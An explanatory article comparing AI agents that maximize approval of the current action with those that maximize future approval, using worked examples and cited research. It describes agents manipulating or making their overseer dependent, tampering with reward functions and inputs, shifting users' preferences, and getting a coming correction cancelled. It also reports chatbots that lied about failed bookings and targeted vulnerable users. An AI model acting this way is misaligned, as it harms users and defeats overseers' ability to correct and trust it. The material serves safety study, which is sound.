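# Maximizing approval of the current action versus maximizing future approval

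## What is the difference between seeking approval now and seeking approval over time?

Many AI systems learn from scores that a person, a group or another AI model gives their behaviour. Developers use these scores to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about what such a system should maximize. It could maximize the score of the action it is about to take, or the total of all the scores it will collect, now and later. On many simple tasks, the two aims lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when an action can change how the judge scores later actions, because an agent that maximizes the total can then gain by influencing the judge instead of doing the task.

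The *overseer* is the person, group or model whose judgement of the agent's actions is used to choose those actions or to train the agent. *Approval* is the overseer's rating of an action, based partly on the consequences the overseer expects it to have.

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In each *step*, the agent starts in some situation, or *state*, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A step can take any amount of time. It might be a motor command to a robot arm, a reply in a conversation or a week's work. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and is now usually a large neural network. An *episode* is the series of steps over which training adds up reward, such as one game of chess. The *return* is the sum of the current reward and the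 later rewards in the episode.

Designers often make later rewards count for less. They pick a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a rating of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. At γ = 1 it counts in full, and at γ = 0 it does not count.

### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described an agent that seeks approval now in a December 2014 essay. He imagined a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this an *approval-directed agent*. He contrasted it with the goal-directed agent that most writing on AI risk assumed, which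 takes whatever actions bring about its preferred outcome.

As a concrete example, he supposed that programmers had a system that could assign probabilities to statements in plain English. They would use it to predict how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. They would repeat this for every action and have Arthur take the one with the highest predicted rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself, because Arthur uses predictions of his ratings.

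Consequences still matter, because Christiano says Hugh should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to turn out better. The spacing of the ratings matters too. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. But this scale treats a collapse and a needless detour as equally bad. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is less than the detour's 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

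### The two rules

Write A(*s*, *a*) for the overseer's approval of action *a* in state *s*. An agent that seeks approval now follows this rule:

> choose the action *a* that maximizes A(*s*, *a*)

An agent that seeks approval over time follows a longer one:

> choose the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of A(*s*, *a*) + γ·A(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²·A(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the next states, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the actions the agent will take in them, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. When γ is 0, every term after the first disappears, so the short rule is a special case of the long one. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the same two rules for rewards in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the long rule. They note that the short rule is sometimes described as a greedy policy and amounts to a discount factor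 of 0 or an effective horizon of one step. Training by the short rule is called *myopic* in the literature, though one-step optimization is a plainer name.

Although the notation doesn't show it, the state includes the overseer, Hugh, as well as the task. It covers what he knows, whom he relies on, and how closely he is paying attention. An action that changes Hugh therefore changes the ratings in all the later terms of the long rule, while the short rule has no later terms.

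Arthur applies its rule directly, by estimating ratings and comparing them. A present-day language model need not do this explicitly. Its developers apply the rule during training, when an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is either the action's own rating or the return, which also includes later ratings. Whether the trained network makes its decisions by the same rule is an empirical question.

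### Ten weekly reports

An example with numbers shows what each rule picks. An AI assistant writes a report for a manager every week for ten weeks, and the manager rates each week's work out of 10. The assistant has these options:

| What the assistant does this week | Rating this week | Ratings in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest report | 6 | No change |
| Writes a flattering report | 7 | No change |
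| Makes the manager dependent on the assistant | 2 | 10 for every report |

The last option might be to move the company's figures into a form that only the assistant can read. The manager gets little use out of that week's work, so he rates it 2. After that, he has no independent way to find fault, and he gives every report a 10. This is a *setup action*, which is poor now but raises later ratings by changing the overseer or the *feedback channel* (everything that carries the overseer's judgement to the learning algorithm).

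An agent following the one-step rule compares ratings of 6, 7 and 2, and picks flattery, which earns the 7. The manager is no different the following week, so the agent picks flattery again, and it does the same every week until the end. An agent that adds up undiscounted ratings over the ten weeks does better to start with the setup action, which leads to a total of 92 points, compared with 70 for steady flattery.

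The one-step rule keeps the assistant from making the manager dependent, but it does not produce an honest report. The manager likes flattery slightly better, and the rule favors whatever the manager prefers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own one-step method. It cannot prevent sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, when a single sycophantic reply earns a higher reward than a truthful one.

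A one-step agent rejects the setup action only because the manager rates that week a 2. If he were glad to be rid of his spreadsheets and rated the week an 8, the one-step agent would take the setup action too. The one-step rule only removes the later run of 10s as a reason for taking it.

### How far the rating reaches

A discount factor of 0 leads to short-sighted behaviour if the manager rates only how pleasant the reports are to read. But the manager can also consider how three months of flattering reports would affect his decisions. He might then rate the honest report higher, in which case an assistant following the one-step rule would choose it. The assistant would still be maximizing a single week's rating, but that rating would reflect the manager's concern for the coming months.

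A designer can set two time horizons separately: how far ahead the overseer looks when scoring an action, and how many steps' worth of scores the agent, or the algorithm that trains it, adds together. Many game-playing programs combine a short horizon for the rating with a long one for the optimizer. Each reward records only what has just happened, such as a coin collected or a life lost, and all the foresight comes from adding rewards over many steps. By contrast, in Christiano's example, the overseer, Hugh, may rate a chess move highly because he expects it to win a pawn fifteen moves later, and the agent, Arthur, will play it based on that rating alone.

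The MONA paper builds a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, on this second arrangement. The algorithm optimizes one step at a time, while the overseer's rating estimates how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that a reward for outcomes will often be zero for an intermediate plan, because the plan has not achieved anything yet. The approval reward, he said, is mostly there to judge what the intermediate action will do in the long run.

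Either arrangement can produce an agent that appears to plan ahead, but the plan comes from a different source in each. Under the long rule, training can reinforce early actions that lead to high ratings later, whether or not the overseer understands the connection. Under the short rule with a far-sighted rating, an early action earns credit only if the overseer can see, at the time, why it should help. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the point of the method, because the agent's foresight is then of a kind that makes sense to the overseer. However, the agent also gets no credit for good plans whose merit the overseer cannot see.

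How long the overseer thinks is separate from how far ahead the overseer looks. A chess program can choose a move from its network's first guess or after searching through thousands of continuations. Either way it is choosing only the next move, but the search uses far more computation. Christiano's proposal resembles the search, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say about an action after considering it at length.

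### An agent that works on its judge

Christiano used AIXI to contrast his approach with a manipulative agent. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes the reward it will receive over its future. In one version of the 2014 proposal, Arthur learns from examples. Hugh rates some actions, which may include ones Arthur did not take, and Arthur predicts the rest. A clever enough Arthur eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever number Hugh will enter. AIXI would learn this too, and would then have a reason to influence Hugh or take over his keyboard, since higher entries later would raise its total reward. Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating at the current step, and Christiano wrote that it would make no effort to manipulate the judgements.

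Christiano first stated that claim too strongly. Readers pointed out that an agent with a horizon of one step could still try to seize the keyboard if a single action were enough, and he agreed that the version of Arthur that learns from examples would show some of this undesired behaviour. But he found the one-step case less frightening, because an agent that must complete its takeover within one step has far fewer ways to do it than an agent that can spend a hundred steps preparing.

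Steven Byrnes (2026) restates the distinction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is a family of training schemes that Christiano hoped would produce approval-directed agents. Byrnes does not expect them to work very well.) Byrnes argues that an agent that maximizes the output of a human's evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to get a high output. If plans are instead evaluated by the human as he is now, a plan to brainwash him will generally score badly, and the agent will drop it.

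Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work this way. His example is Alex, who admires an honest man named Hugh and takes pride in being honest too. Alex may be sure that he could trick Hugh into thinking well of him, and Hugh's good opinion would delight him. He still recoils from the plan, because when he considers it he imagines Hugh being appalled. This is an argument by analogy, and Byrnes says he does not know how to get from it to a safe AI. The example does show that the overseer has to evaluate an action before it affects him. Setting γ = 0 does not guarantee this, because a rule that looks at only one step can still use a rating given afterwards.

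### Why rate actions at all?

Christiano also favored evaluating each action separately because he expected approval of actions to be much easier to define than the goodness of outcomes. To give an agent the right goal, someone has to be able to say which futures are good, and those futures may be as alien to us as our world would be to the first farmers. He thought people would have to become radically wiser, and radically different, before they could judge such futures. To rate an action, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows.

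He illustrated this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think as Arthur has. If Hugh does that well, Arthur can choose as well by predicting Hugh's judgement as by predicting where the diamond is. Because the thinking takes hours rather than centuries, real people with AI assistants could do it, and a developer could train a system on their answers.

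An agent that seeks approval over time loses much of this advantage. It also consults ratings, but it aims for a high total, which is an outcome, so it will favour any sequence of actions that produces one. For it to behave well, its designer must make sure it can't get a high total by deceiving the overseer or making them dependent. The designer of a one-step agent has to make sure each action is rated correctly as it comes up, which can still be hard, as the flattering reports show.

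One objection is that Hugh judges actions only by their consequences, so the difficulty of saying what he values has only moved elsewhere. Christiano accepted that Hugh must reason about how well an action serves his ends, but replied that the difficulty is now in Arthur's predictions of Hugh, where he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and somebody notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the error and resist correction.

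He argued this further in a later post on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. He grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn what the user would prefer them to do. He called all of them *act-based* because they go by what the user wants done in the short term. He argued that even a very crude model of human beings is enough to predict that the user would not approve of an action that kills him, so a wide range of behaviours around the right one are good enough. These include asking the user what to do and not manipulating him, and they lead back towards the right behaviour over time.

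Christiano was less sure where the short term ends. A chess player has preferences about the next move, keeping the bishop, winning the game, the respect a win would bring his research team, and living a fulfilling life. Christiano said he did not know where along this scale errors become dangerous.

The best case against Christiano's optimism is in the comments under the Arbital post. By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals, expected a system that predicts humans to form generalizations such as "the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility", with a notion of utility slightly different from the human's own. The system might then kill its users because doing so would maximize expected utility under that mistaken notion. Christiano answered that any human would find it comically bad to predict that the users would approve, and that the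 open question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice this.

Ryan Carey, another commenter, made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. Actions close to what people ordinarily do may well be good enough, but a maximizing agent does not draw from ordinary actions. It searches for the action with the highest estimated approval, and that search tends to find actions for which the estimate is wrong. This applies to the short rule as much as to the long one, so an overseer who rates one action too highly can still mislead a one-step agent. But the short rule gives the agent no reason to prepare now for misplaced approval it might receive nine weeks later.

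## Why does seeking future approval reward control over the overseer?

In the ten-week example, making the manager dependent earns a total of 92 points, compared with 70 for flattery and 60 for honest reports. The assistant gives up 5 points in the setup week, when it earns 2 instead of the 7 that flattery would have earned. In each of the nine later weeks, it earns 3 points more than it would have with flattery, for a gain of 27.

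Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many weeks are left. In a two-week job, flattery earns 14 points and the setup action earns 12. In a three-week job, the setup action earns more, 22 points to 21. In the ten-week job, the assistant could wait until week eight to take the setup action and still finish a point ahead, but it loses 3 points for every week it waits. An agent that adds up ratings therefore does best to take control early.

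### When a setup action pays

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose a setup action costs *c* points now, compared with the best ordinary action, and then gains *g* points at every later step. With discounting, the gain is worth *g*γ one step from now, *g*γ² a step after that, and so on. If the work continues indefinitely, these gains add up to *g*γ/(1 − γ), so the setup action pays when

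> *c* < *g*γ / (1 − γ)

In the example, *c* is 5 and *g* is 3, so the setup action is worth taking at any γ above 0.625. If the job lasts exactly ten weeks, the gains stop after nine terms, which raises the threshold to about 0.63. When γ is 0, the right-hand side is also 0, so no setup action with a positive *c* is worth taking.

The right-hand side rises steeply as γ approaches 1. A gain of 3 points a week makes up for a loss of 3 points at γ = 0.5, 27 points at γ = 0.9 and 297 points at γ = 0.99. The assistant can lose at most 7 points in one bad week, so a long preparation can be worthwhile at a high γ. At γ = 0.99, it would do better to earn nothing for 35 weeks and then 10 points a week forever than to flatter the manager throughout. Longer episodes also strengthen the incentive to seek control. Without discounting, each extra week adds 3 points to the gain and nothing to the loss.

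A stricter overseer can make the problem worse. If the manager saw through flattery and rated it below 6, the assistant's best ordinary option would be the honest report. By taking the setup action, the assistant would then lose 4 points and gain 4 a week, and the threshold would fall from 0.625 to 0.5. The weekly gain is the difference between the rating a captured manager gives and the best rating the assistant could get without capturing him, so it is largest when good ratings are hard to get through ordinary work. If ordinary work already got a 10 every week, the assistant would gain nothing from controlling the manager.

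These calculations assume that the setup action always succeeds. If it can fail, and the only penalty for failure is the lost week, a 19% chance of success is enough to make the attempt worthwhile over ten weeks. If the manager replaces the assistant after a failure, so that it earns nothing more, the chance of success has to be about 76%. The threat of replacement works well as a deterrent against an assistant that usually gets caught, but one that succeeds nine times out of ten would still expect 83 points from trying, compared with 70 from flattery. More capable agents may also find setup actions that sacrifice fewer points or leave the overseer more dependent. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence about a strong one, since the two can behave differently even with the same objective.

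### Control incentives

This arithmetic requires listing the options and putting numbers on them. Researchers can sometimes skip both steps by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what affects what in a decision problem. A square stands for the agent's decision, diamonds stand for the quantities it maximizes (its *utilities*), and circles stand for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects.

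*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and maximizes clicks. In the diagram, the choice of posts is the square, the number of clicks is the diamond, and the user's opinions are a circle. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another route runs from posts to opinions and then to clicks. The designers want the algorithm to use the direct route, and not to show polarising content that makes the user's clicks more predictable.

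An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable. To test whether the algorithm has one on a user's opinions, we can compare the clicks its political posts get after shaping his opinions with the clicks the same posts would get if he held the opinions that apolitical posts would have left him with. If the numbers differ, the algorithm's success depends partly on its effect on his opinions. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility.

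Farquhar and colleagues applied this criterion to each action separately under the two training rules. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the state it leads to, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state affects a reward, and every reward is a utility. An agent trained on the return therefore has a control incentive on the current state (the one the action immediately brings about), the current reward, and all later states and rewards (Theorem 3.1). A one-step agent has a control incentive only on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's current approval.

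For the weekly reports, both rules give a diagram with the same arrows. Making the manager dependent in week one would raise his later ratings under either rule. But when the agent chooses its week-one action under the one-step rule, the later ratings are circles instead of diamonds.

The current approval is still a diamond, so the assistant still tries to raise it. If this week's report can change something about the manager that affects this week's rating, that thing lies on the path from the report to the rating. Farquhar and colleagues say that a one-step agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A false promise in the assistant's report about next quarter's profits can raise this week's rating.

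The theorem can use a diagram to prove that an agent has no reason to influence something, but not that it has one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing may depend on another. When an agent is trained on the return, the diagram therefore doesn't settle whether controlling the manager would increase that return. The answer depends on how much reward the agent loses by taking control, how much it gains afterwards, and the discount factor.

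### What there is to control

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by the part of the reward process that the agent changes. It can change the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a score, or the human feedback that trains that program. It can also change the inputs, meaning the information the program receives. Their analysis assumes that what people want from the agent stays fixed. In the example of the recommended posts it does not, which adds the overseer's own preferences to the list. In the case of the weekly reports, the assistant might do any of these things:

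| What the assistant changes | How it might do so |
|---|---|
| The reward function | Edits the program that turns the manager's comments into scores |
| The feedback that trains it | Keeps the manager's complaints from reaching the developers who update that program |
| The inputs | Hides the company figures that would expose its mistakes |
| The manager's preferences | Gets him to like optimistic reports better than accurate ones |

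Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first two with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. If the agent visits a square marked "user", the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the payments for rocks and diamonds itself. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to make both of them pay, then collect both. (One proposed remedy is to have the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now.)

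In another version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the camera's picture, and it gets the most reward by filling its view with them and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still works as its designers wrote it, but its input is false. Likewise, a manager who has lost access to the company's figures gives sincere 10s because nothing he sees looks wrong.

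They distinguish tampering from exploiting a flaw that already exists, which they call gaming the reward function. Flattering a manager who already likes flattery is gaming, while making him dependent is tampering because it creates a new weakness. Maximizing future approval can reward either, but an agent has a special reason to create weaknesses if it will still be collecting ratings after they appear.

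A change in the overseer's preferences is the hardest of these to notice. Afterward, the records can be accurate and the overseer can be well informed, and his rating matches what he really thinks, but not what he would have thought if the agent had left him alone. To detect the change, someone has to compare him with an earlier or imagined version of himself.

### Recommenders that change their users

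Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with simulated people in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Recommender systems had traditionally aimed at users' current desires, but companies were increasingly using reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. The usual engagement measures don't count changes in users' preferences, good or bad, so a system could completely overwrite a user's tastes and still seem to perform well as long as the user stayed engaged.

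In the simulation, a recommender repeatedly offers a user a selection of content, and the user picks an item. The better the item matches the user's current preferences, the more engagement it produces. Users' preferences shift over time towards ones they expect the available content to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

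They trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-term engagement. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. A third recommender also maximized over the long term, but its objective included all three scores. The table gives the totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

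| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but the content users ended up choosing had about zero value by their initial preferences. The long-term recommender had moved most users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region. The one-step recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but not as far. It wasn't rewarded for this shift, which was a by-product of giving users what they wanted at each moment.

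The third recommender, in the last row, also planned ahead, but it did best on the two measures meant to detect unwanted influence, which complicates the case against long horizons. It did well partly because its training included those measures, but a one-step recommender with the same three-part objective scored only 3.61 and 3.10. The long horizon made the recommender better at pursuing its objective, and the outcome for users depended on whether that objective gave any weight to their earlier preferences.

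The experiment shows that the incentive can produce the expected behaviour, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the horizon had a similar effect in a simpler world. An agent on a grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The researchers calculated policies for a range of horizons and gave each agent an accurate rating of how much an action helped the intended task. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

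### Chatbots trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers added up the ratings within each conversation, then trained Llama to produce more replies like those in the highest-scoring conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-scoring ones.

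The conversations covered four situations. In the first, the user tells the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as an urge to drink or steal, and rates the chatbot well for encouraging it. In the second, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this. In the third, the user asks for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, the user asks about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. Similar problems appeared when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

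The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. Even when 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An overseer who sampled a few dozen of these conversations could easily miss the problem. The chatbot also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

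The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

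This is good evidence that training on user feedback can teach a model to exploit those users, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a long horizon. The conversations about harmful urges and politics contained only one reply from the chatbot, so there was no later approval to seek, and the one-step rule and the long rule would reward the same replies. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" instead of tampering because the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had, without changing the users in a deep or lasting way.

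The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to a setup action. The chatbot gives advice, the user decides what to do, and the user's experience affects the next rating. The simulated users had a good time if they took the risk, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers and push them to take it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should have given the chatbot more opportunity to act for the sake of later ratings, but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, and they concluded that their method was not good enough at optimizing over many steps.

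### From an incentive to a policy

That result illustrates a gap in the theoretical argument. A control incentive concerns the best possible policy for an objective, but training may not find that policy. Farquhar and colleagues found the same gap in an auction experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was sure to have the higher spending limit in half of them. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. During training they tried ways to cooperate, including opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01 that secretly signalled their limits, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under one-step training. The researchers blamed the training set-up, which had to update several agents over long episodes.

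We cannot infer why a policy exploits its overseer from its incentive to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions. A control incentive exists when the best policies would benefit from controlling something, whereas an intention depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Training can make manipulation more likely without giving the model an explicit plan to manipulate. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, often while also showing a willingness to deceive the user for his supposed benefit. This written reasoning is weak evidence about intentions either way, because it may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

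Removing the incentive does not guarantee a safe policy either. A model may have picked up aims from other parts of its training, and an action that looks good now can happen to be the first step of a longer reward hack. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a longer horizon always leads to a higher return. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better path and ends with 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and ends with −91. They still expect accidental reward hacks to be much less dangerous than ones that training searches for, because plans that look good for a long time and turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

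## Should the overseer judge an action before or after being influenced by it?

In the weekly-report example, the manager rates the setup week a 2. Suppose we ask him about the same week a month later, when he relies on the assistant for every figure and has half forgotten how he used to work, and he gives it a 9. Both ratings measure his approval of the same action, so telling an agent to maximize current approval does not settle what it should do unless someone also specifies which rating counts.

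The notation A(*s*, *a*) hides this choice, because the overseer is part of the state. Let θ (theta) stand for everything about the overseer that affects his ratings, such as what he knows, what he likes and whom he depends on. A(*a*; θ) is then the rating that an overseer in condition θ gives action *a*. If θ₀ is the manager before the action and θₐ is the manager afterwards, there are two kinds of approval:

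- *Pre-action approval* is A(*a*; θ₀), which is 2 for the setup week.
- *Post-influence approval* is A(*a*; θₐ), which is 9 for the setup week.

An overseer who judges actions before being influenced by them compares all the options from the same point of view. If the overseer judges afterward, each option is judged by the version of the overseer it produces, so an option can win by making the overseer more lenient.

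### The setup week under two judges

Flattery doesn't change the manager, so both judges give it a 7. For the ten-week job, suppose the assistant follows the setup week with nine flattering reports. The dependent manager rates each report 10, whereas the original manager would rate it 7. In the bottom row of the table, the same manager judges all ten weeks.

| | Manager as he was before the setup week | Manager as he is after it |
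|---|---|---|
| One week | Flattery wins, 7 to 2 | Setup wins, 9 to 7 |
| Ten weeks | Flattery wins, 70 to 65 | Setup wins, 99 to 70 |

Here the choice of judge determines which option scores higher at both horizons. The setup week loses 5 points by the earlier manager's standards and never recovers them, however long the job lasts. By the later manager's standards, it is 2 points ahead immediately and gains another 3 every week.

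When the judge changes partway through, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, which option wins depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The earlier total of 92 came from this arrangement, with the original manager rating the setup week and the dependent manager rating the rest. Asking for each rating in advance therefore doesn't protect the manager from an agent that adds ratings up, nor does having the agent look only one step ahead if the rating comes after the action.

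A designer can get pre-action approval by having the manager rate a proposal before the assistant carries it out, or by predicting what he would say. The proposal itself may still mislead him. Decoupling, which means learning from ratings of actions sampled independently of the one taken, can also weaken an action's influence on its own rating.

### Both judges in Christiano's proposal

Christiano's versions of Arthur differ on whether Hugh judges an action before or after being influenced by it. One version predicts the considered rating that Hugh, as he is now, would give the action, so nothing Arthur does afterwards can change that rating.

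In the version that learns from examples, Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, including after Arthur has taken it. Christiano noted that Arthur's predictions of these ratings depend on its predictions about itself, because Arthur's actions now affect what Hugh does later. If Arthur can foresee that Hugh would enter a 9 after becoming dependent on it, Arthur has a reason to make him dependent, even though it is still maximizing the rating of a single action. The readers who worried that Arthur might seize Hugh's keyboard in one step identified the same weakness.

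The Hugh in the hypothetical question also differs from the real one, because thinking changes people. Christiano worried that someone who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or become convinced he was living in a simulation. He expected a few hours of thought to be much safer, especially if Hugh spent them at his desk under normal conditions.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

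Designers of agents that can modify themselves face a similar choice. Everitt and colleagues trace one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents able to rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His agents evaluate the futures they simulate with the reward function they have at the moment of choosing. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. If R(*s*; θ) is the reward that a reward function θ gives to state *s*, an ordinary agent choosing at step *k* maximizes the expected value of

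> R(*s*ₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(*s*ₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

while a current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

> R(*s*ₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(*s*ₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, an ordinary agent does best by changing its reward function to reward both. A current-reward-function agent gains nothing by adding a reward for diamonds, because it evaluates its plans with the present function, which mistakenly rewards only rocks.

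But at the next step, the agent evaluates its plans with whatever reward function it has by then. If the function has changed, the agent may undo its own work. It might carry rocks into the goal area for several steps, then take them out again to make room for diamonds. So the designer must decide whether the agent should anticipate such changes when it plans.

An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function has a reason to prevent them, because its later actions would serve a different aim. In the grid world, it avoids the square where the user would correct its reward function and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future changes plans as if its present reward function will govern everything it does. It doesn't avoid that square, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds as intended.

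The weekly reports example can show what each agent would do about a coming correction. Suppose the manager will take an accounting course after week four and will prefer honest reports to flattering ones from then on. In week one, the assistant plans all ten weeks using the manager's current ratings, which are 7 for flattery and 6 for honesty.

- **If it anticipates the change**, it expects to write four flattering reports and six honest ones, for a total of 64. It would do better to spend a week getting the course cancelled, even if the manager rated that week a 2, because nine flattering reports would bring the total to 65.
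- **If it ignores the change**, it expects a total of 70 whether or not the course goes ahead. Getting the course cancelled could only cost it points.

The second assistant accepts correction but has no reason to seek it. If the user's square in the grid world were far from the rocks, the assistant would never visit that square. It also has no reason to guard its reward function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

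The learning algorithm may determine which judgment the agent optimizes for, even if no one chooses deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the agent will choose the best available actions afterwards, may naturally ignore future changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally anticipate them.

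These results depend on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption often fails for a human overseer. A program that calculates rewards may satisfy it, but a manager's opinions also affect budgets, hiring and what the company sells. An assistant that evaluates everything by the manager's current opinions could therefore still have a reason to influence his future opinions, because they will affect his decisions.

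A one-step agent leaves later actions out of its calculation, so it has no future aim to protect. Whether it accepts correction depends on how the overseer rates accepting it. Christiano said that an approval-directed agent inherits its stability from its overseer. Hugh, the overseer, approves or disapproves of actions that would change how Arthur, the agent, makes decisions, and so determines whether Arthur keeps making them the same way. Christiano expected Hugh to become wiser and better informed while his values stayed the same. But if an action changes Hugh's values, Arthur's behaviour will follow the new values from then on.

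### When the later judge knows better

So far, the later manager has been the corrupted one, but the same ratings could also come from a manager whose judgment has improved. Suppose the assistant spends the first week moving the company's figures into a better accounting system. The manager finds the new system confusing and rates the week a 2. A month later, he has learned to use it and catches errors he used to miss, so he rates that same week a 9. If only the earlier manager's opinion counts, the assistant will never make the change.

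Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem in a model where a person's reward function depends on their *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure +100. Before he is converted, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, but afterwards he always wants to see it and would want the system to convert him again if he lost interest.

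Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, even though most readers will side with ordinary Bob in this one. We therefore may not be able to tell from the ratings alone which judge is right. Someone has to decide what kind of change occurred, for instance whether Bob learned something true.

Even without manipulation, the later judge isn't always better informed. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Following her earlier instruction would override an adult's wishes about her own dinner, but following the later one would abandon a commitment she made for exactly this situation.

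### Eight ways to choose the judge

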